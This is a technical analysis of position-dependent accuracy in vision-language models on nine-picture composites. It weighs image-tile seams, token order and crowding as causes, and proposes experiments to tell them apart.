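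LLaVA-v1.6 only partly fits. Its accuracy in the centre cell tied for the lowest of the nine, but it did better on side pictures than on corner pictures. In the top row, it scored 77.8% on the picture cut by the vertical seam, compared with 75.7% and 71.7% on the uncut pictures beside it.

LLaVA-NeXT's results contradict the prediction. In every row, it did best on the picture in the middle column, which the vertical seam crosses, beating the average of the other two by about 8 or 9 points. LLaVA-v1.6 has the same seams, so the cut alone can't explain its weak centre. Either whether the cut does harm depends on something about the model, or the weak centre has another cause.

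These figures suggest that seams may have affected InternVL3's results, but they don't prove it. Only one of the three models with expected seams shows the whole pattern, and crowding could also explain it. A corner picture shares a side with two others, a side picture with three, and the centre picture with four. If neighbouring pictures reduce accuracy, it would fall in the same order as with seams.

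Crowding might explain the small gaps in the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was least accurate in the middle column of every row, by 1.6 points on average. Zhu, Bai and colleagues then tried a remedy, Balanced Position Assignment (BaPA), which gives all image tokens the same position number. With BaPA, the middle column was still 1.6 points behind, so neither seams nor position numbers can account for that loss. InternVL3 may have both a similar weakness and a seam effect, but we can't tell from one model how much each contributes.

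### Whether the gap survives the remedies

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* tests a remedy that adds an average of all image tokens to each one. With it, InternVL3 scored 86.7% in the corners, 85.0% at the sides and 82.9% in the centre, and the gap between corners and centre grew slightly, from 3.4 to 3.8 points. A seam effect should persist, because the remedy doesn't change the tiles or how the encoder processes them. But the remedy raised InternVL3's average score by only 1.5 points, so it may have been too weak to correct a fault in the language model.

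BaPA appears to give stronger evidence against seams as the cause of the errors. It raised LLaVA-NeXT's average from 65.0% to 96.4% without retraining the model or changing the tiles, and the nine cells ended up within about half a point of one another. If the model really recognised 96% of the pictures in every cell, the seams can't have destroyed much of the information this task needed.

However, this result has the same weakness as the later remedy's result, because the correct answer is always "yes". A model that can't place its image tokens correctly might answer "yes" to almost any question. If LLaVA-NeXT also answered "yes" to 96% of composites without a matching picture, the improvement would not show that it had become better at finding matches.

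(One figure in the BaPA results looks like seam damage but is probably a misprint. The table gives LLaVA-v1.6 an accuracy of 84.47% in the top middle cell and 92.5% or more everywhere else. The printed average of 93.78% requires that cell to be 94.47%. The printed variance of 9.97 does use the lower number, and would be about 0.6 with the higher one.)

The two versions of the paper also give different causes for the problem, based on much the same evidence. *From Bias to Balance* attributes it to the position numbers that RoPE uses, while the later version attributes it to the causal mask. Both rely on tests that seem to rule out the encoder as the cause, so it matters what those tests could detect.

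### What the encoder tests could detect

In one of these tests, the similarity between a picture's features and its caption hardly changed when the picture moved from cell to cell. But a seam between tiles could seriously damage nearby features without changing this similarity much. InternVL3 turns four tiles into 1,024 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The centre picture covers about 114 of these tokens, and about 39 of those touch a seam. If the comparison averages all the tokens, those touching a seam make up less than 4% of the average.

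Cut pictures may also remain similar to their captions. If a seam divides a dog, the encoder can still produce dog-like features for each half, and their average will match the word "dog". But the encoder may have failed to relate the halves, which matters more for a caption like "a dog with a ball in its mouth" or for printed text.

Averaging over 1,000 pictures can also hide failures. InternVL3's gap between corners and centre corresponds to 34 pictures in 1,000. If those 34 each lost a tenth of their similarity and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by about 0.3%, and a heat map of average similarity would look stable.

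A more sensitive test would use only the tokens that cover the picture, check whether they match its caption better than the other 999 captions, and count the mistakes in each cell. More mistakes at the sides and centre than in the corners would suggest a problem in the encoder, though the seam would not necessarily be the cause.

The masking test covered one of 400 small regions at a time with white. If the regions form a 20-by-20 grid, each is 42 pixels wide and the seam at column 420 falls between the tenth and eleventh regions, so each white square hides pixels in only one tile. The test can show that both halves of a cut picture affect the answer, but not that the model combined them correctly.

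The resolution experiment in the appendix doesn't help with seams either, because it covers only Qwen2.5-VL, which has no tiles.

The same experiment with InternVL3 would be much more informative, because its tiling rule treats these three sizes differently:

| Composite | Tiles | Position of the seams |
|---|---|---|
| 600 × 600 pixels | 1 | None |
| 840 × 840 pixels | 2 × 2 | Through the middle row and column of pictures |
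| 960 × 960 pixels | 3 × 3 | Exactly between the pictures |

If seams cause the gap between corners and centre, the gap should be large at 840 pixels and small at 600 and 960. With each increase in size, the pictures in the encoder's input get larger and the number of tokens rises, so an effect of either would more likely change the gap steadily in one direction. A gap that is large only at 840 pixels would therefore be good evidence for seams. The test needs no retraining or changes to the model's code.

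### What reverses with the token order

The models that Xing and colleagues trained take a single 336-pixel image, so there are no seams in their accuracy maps. Any other effect of preprocessing was the same for the raster-order model and the reversed one. The two counts at each position can therefore be split into a part that stays the same and a part that reverses:

part that stays = (raster count + reversed count) / 2

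part that reverses = (raster count − reversed count) / 2

The raster-order count is the sum of the two parts, and the reversed-order count is the first part minus the second. Each count below is out of 3,000 objects.

| Position | Raster order | Reverse order | Part that stays | Part that reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, left column | 1,013 | 1,226 | 1,119.5 | −106.5 |
| Tenth row, third column | 1,563 | 1,419 | 1,491 | +72 |
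| Eleventh row, left column | 1,426 | 1,294 | 1,360 | +66 |
| Bottom row, left column | 1,196 | 1,135 | 1,165.5 | +30.5 |

The part that reverses is negative at the top and positive lower down, as one would expect if token order matters. But the part that stays varies more. Its standard deviation is 102 objects in the left column and 75 in the right, compared with 55 and 47 for the part that reverses. Token order does influence these models, but it accounts for the smaller share of the variation along both sides of the picture.

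The split is approximate. If one model says "yes" more readily than the other, the difference adds a roughly constant amount to the part that reverses. Random differences between the two training runs affect both parts. A token-order effect that weakened both ends of the sequence equally would be unchanged by the reversal, so it would be counted in the part that stays the same.

### The weak bottom row

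The low object count in the bottom row is the clearest feature that doesn't reverse. In the left column, the raster-order model found 230 fewer objects in the bottom row than in the row above, and the reversed model found 159 fewer. Of the raster-order model's drop, 195 objects come from the part that stays the same and 35 from the part that reverses. Other columns also have drops of about 150 to 290 objects.

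Distance from the question can't explain the poor results in the bottom row, because both models did badly there even though that row is nearest to the question in raster order and farthest from it in reverse order. A general weakness at the end of the sequence doesn't fit either. The reversed model's sequence ends with the top row, yet in the ninth column, for example, it found only 38 fewer objects there than in the second row.

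The top row is a less clear case. In the same column, the raster-order model found 156 fewer objects in the top row than in the second, four times the reversed model's drop. Both models are weak in the top left corner, but most of the top row's weakness occurs only with raster order.

The way the test pictures were made may have caused the weak bottom row. Xing and colleagues don't give the sizes of the pasted objects or explain what happened when one didn't fit on the grey template. If the grid position marked an object's top left corner, a large object in the bottom row would lose its lower part. A large object in the right column would lose its right side, and both models tended to be slightly weaker there than in the column next to it.

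The objects can't have disappeared completely. If they had, the encoder would have received the same plain grey image for every position in the bottom row, and a model that always picks its most likely answer would have had the same count at each. But the reversed model's counts in that row range from 1,091 to 1,217. Partial loss of the objects is still possible, as is a weakness of the encoder near the lower border or a habit learned from training photographs. Shrinking the objects until all of them fit at every position would test the partial-loss explanation.

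The maps also show that both models were weak in the eighth row, just below the middle of the picture, and found roughly 70 to 190 more objects in the ninth. Neither model uses tiles, so seams did not cause this weak band, and its cause is unknown. On a map from a tiled model, a similar band could easily be mistaken for seam damage.

### Tests that separate the causes

Several tests could show whether seams cause InternVL3's gap between corners and centre. In the table, "crowding" also includes any other weakness in the centre unrelated to seams or token order.

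| Test | If seams are the cause | If token order is the cause | If crowding is the cause | Confound that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the processed pixels | Seams cut the middle row and column | No particular result | No particular result | A visible cut may be harmless |
| Move the seams between the pictures | Gap shrinks | Gap should mostly stay | Gap stays | The composite moves on its canvas |
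| Change the token order but not the pixels | Gap stays | Gap changes | Gap stays | Each order needs its own training run |
| Use one tile with the same detail | Gap shrinks | Gap may change | Gap stays | Each picture gets fewer tokens |
| Use a layout whose pictures fit inside tiles | Central pictures match the corners | Gap may stay | Central pictures stay weaker | Pictures are smaller and more numerous |

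Inspecting the pixels comes first because it takes only minutes. The experimenter saves the arrays that the encoder receives, undoes the colour adjustment and looks at the images. An 840-pixel composite should produce five images: four tiles and an overview. If InternVL3's encoder received only one, there was no seam, and the seam explanation needs no further tests.

The experimenter can move the seams by placing the unchanged composite on a white canvas of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, where two-by-two tiles meet at column 560 and row 560. The seams still cut the middle row and column of pictures if the composite is centered, but run exactly between pictures if it is in any corner. InternVL3 needs a limit of four tiles for this test because it would otherwise use a three-by-three grid.

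For both InternVL3 and LLaVA-v1.6, each picture keeps the same size, alignment with the patches and neighbours in all of these placements. Its average position over the four corner placements is the same as its position in the central placement, so a steady trend from top to bottom or left to right across the canvas cancels out. A weakness confined to the middle of the canvas would not cancel, but repeating the placements with a single tile would show how large that weakness is without seams.

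To test whether token order causes a weak centre, one model could receive the tokens in rings from the border inwards and another from the centre outwards. This would move the centre from the end of the sequence to the beginning, whereas reversing the usual order leaves it in the middle. Both models would need training from the start, preferably more than once, because a trained model is already adapted to its original order.

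InternVL3 also lets an experimenter change the distance between tokens without changing their order. According to InternVL, the model uses smaller and more flexible position steps for image tokens than for text. With a step of one quarter, for example, 1,280 image tokens span only 320 positions. If a different step changed the accuracy map, distance would be a likely cause, because the pixels, tiles and causal mask would stay the same. An unfamiliar step could also make the model worse overall, so the experimenter would have to compare cells in the map with one another, not just check the average accuracy.

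For the single-tile test, the experimenter shrinks the composite to 448 pixels and gives it to InternVL3, then enlarges that small version to 840 pixels and tests the model again. The enlarged version contains no additional detail, but the software cuts it into four tiles and gives each picture about four times as many tokens, not counting the overview image. Sun and colleagues trained a matched pair of models, one with tiles and one with native-resolution encoding. Running the composites on both would allow a closer comparison.

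The last test replaces the nine pictures with sixteen, in four rows of four. Each picture is 210 pixels wide, so the seams at column 420 and row 420 run between the second and third pictures and cut none of them. The four central pictures still have more neighbours than those in the corners. If the model is still less accurate on the central pictures, crowding or a general weakness in the centre is a more likely cause than the cuts. The central pictures also touch the seams, so the test can't rule out that the encoder handles the borders of its tiles poorly.

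Every version of these tests should also include composites in which no picture matches the caption.
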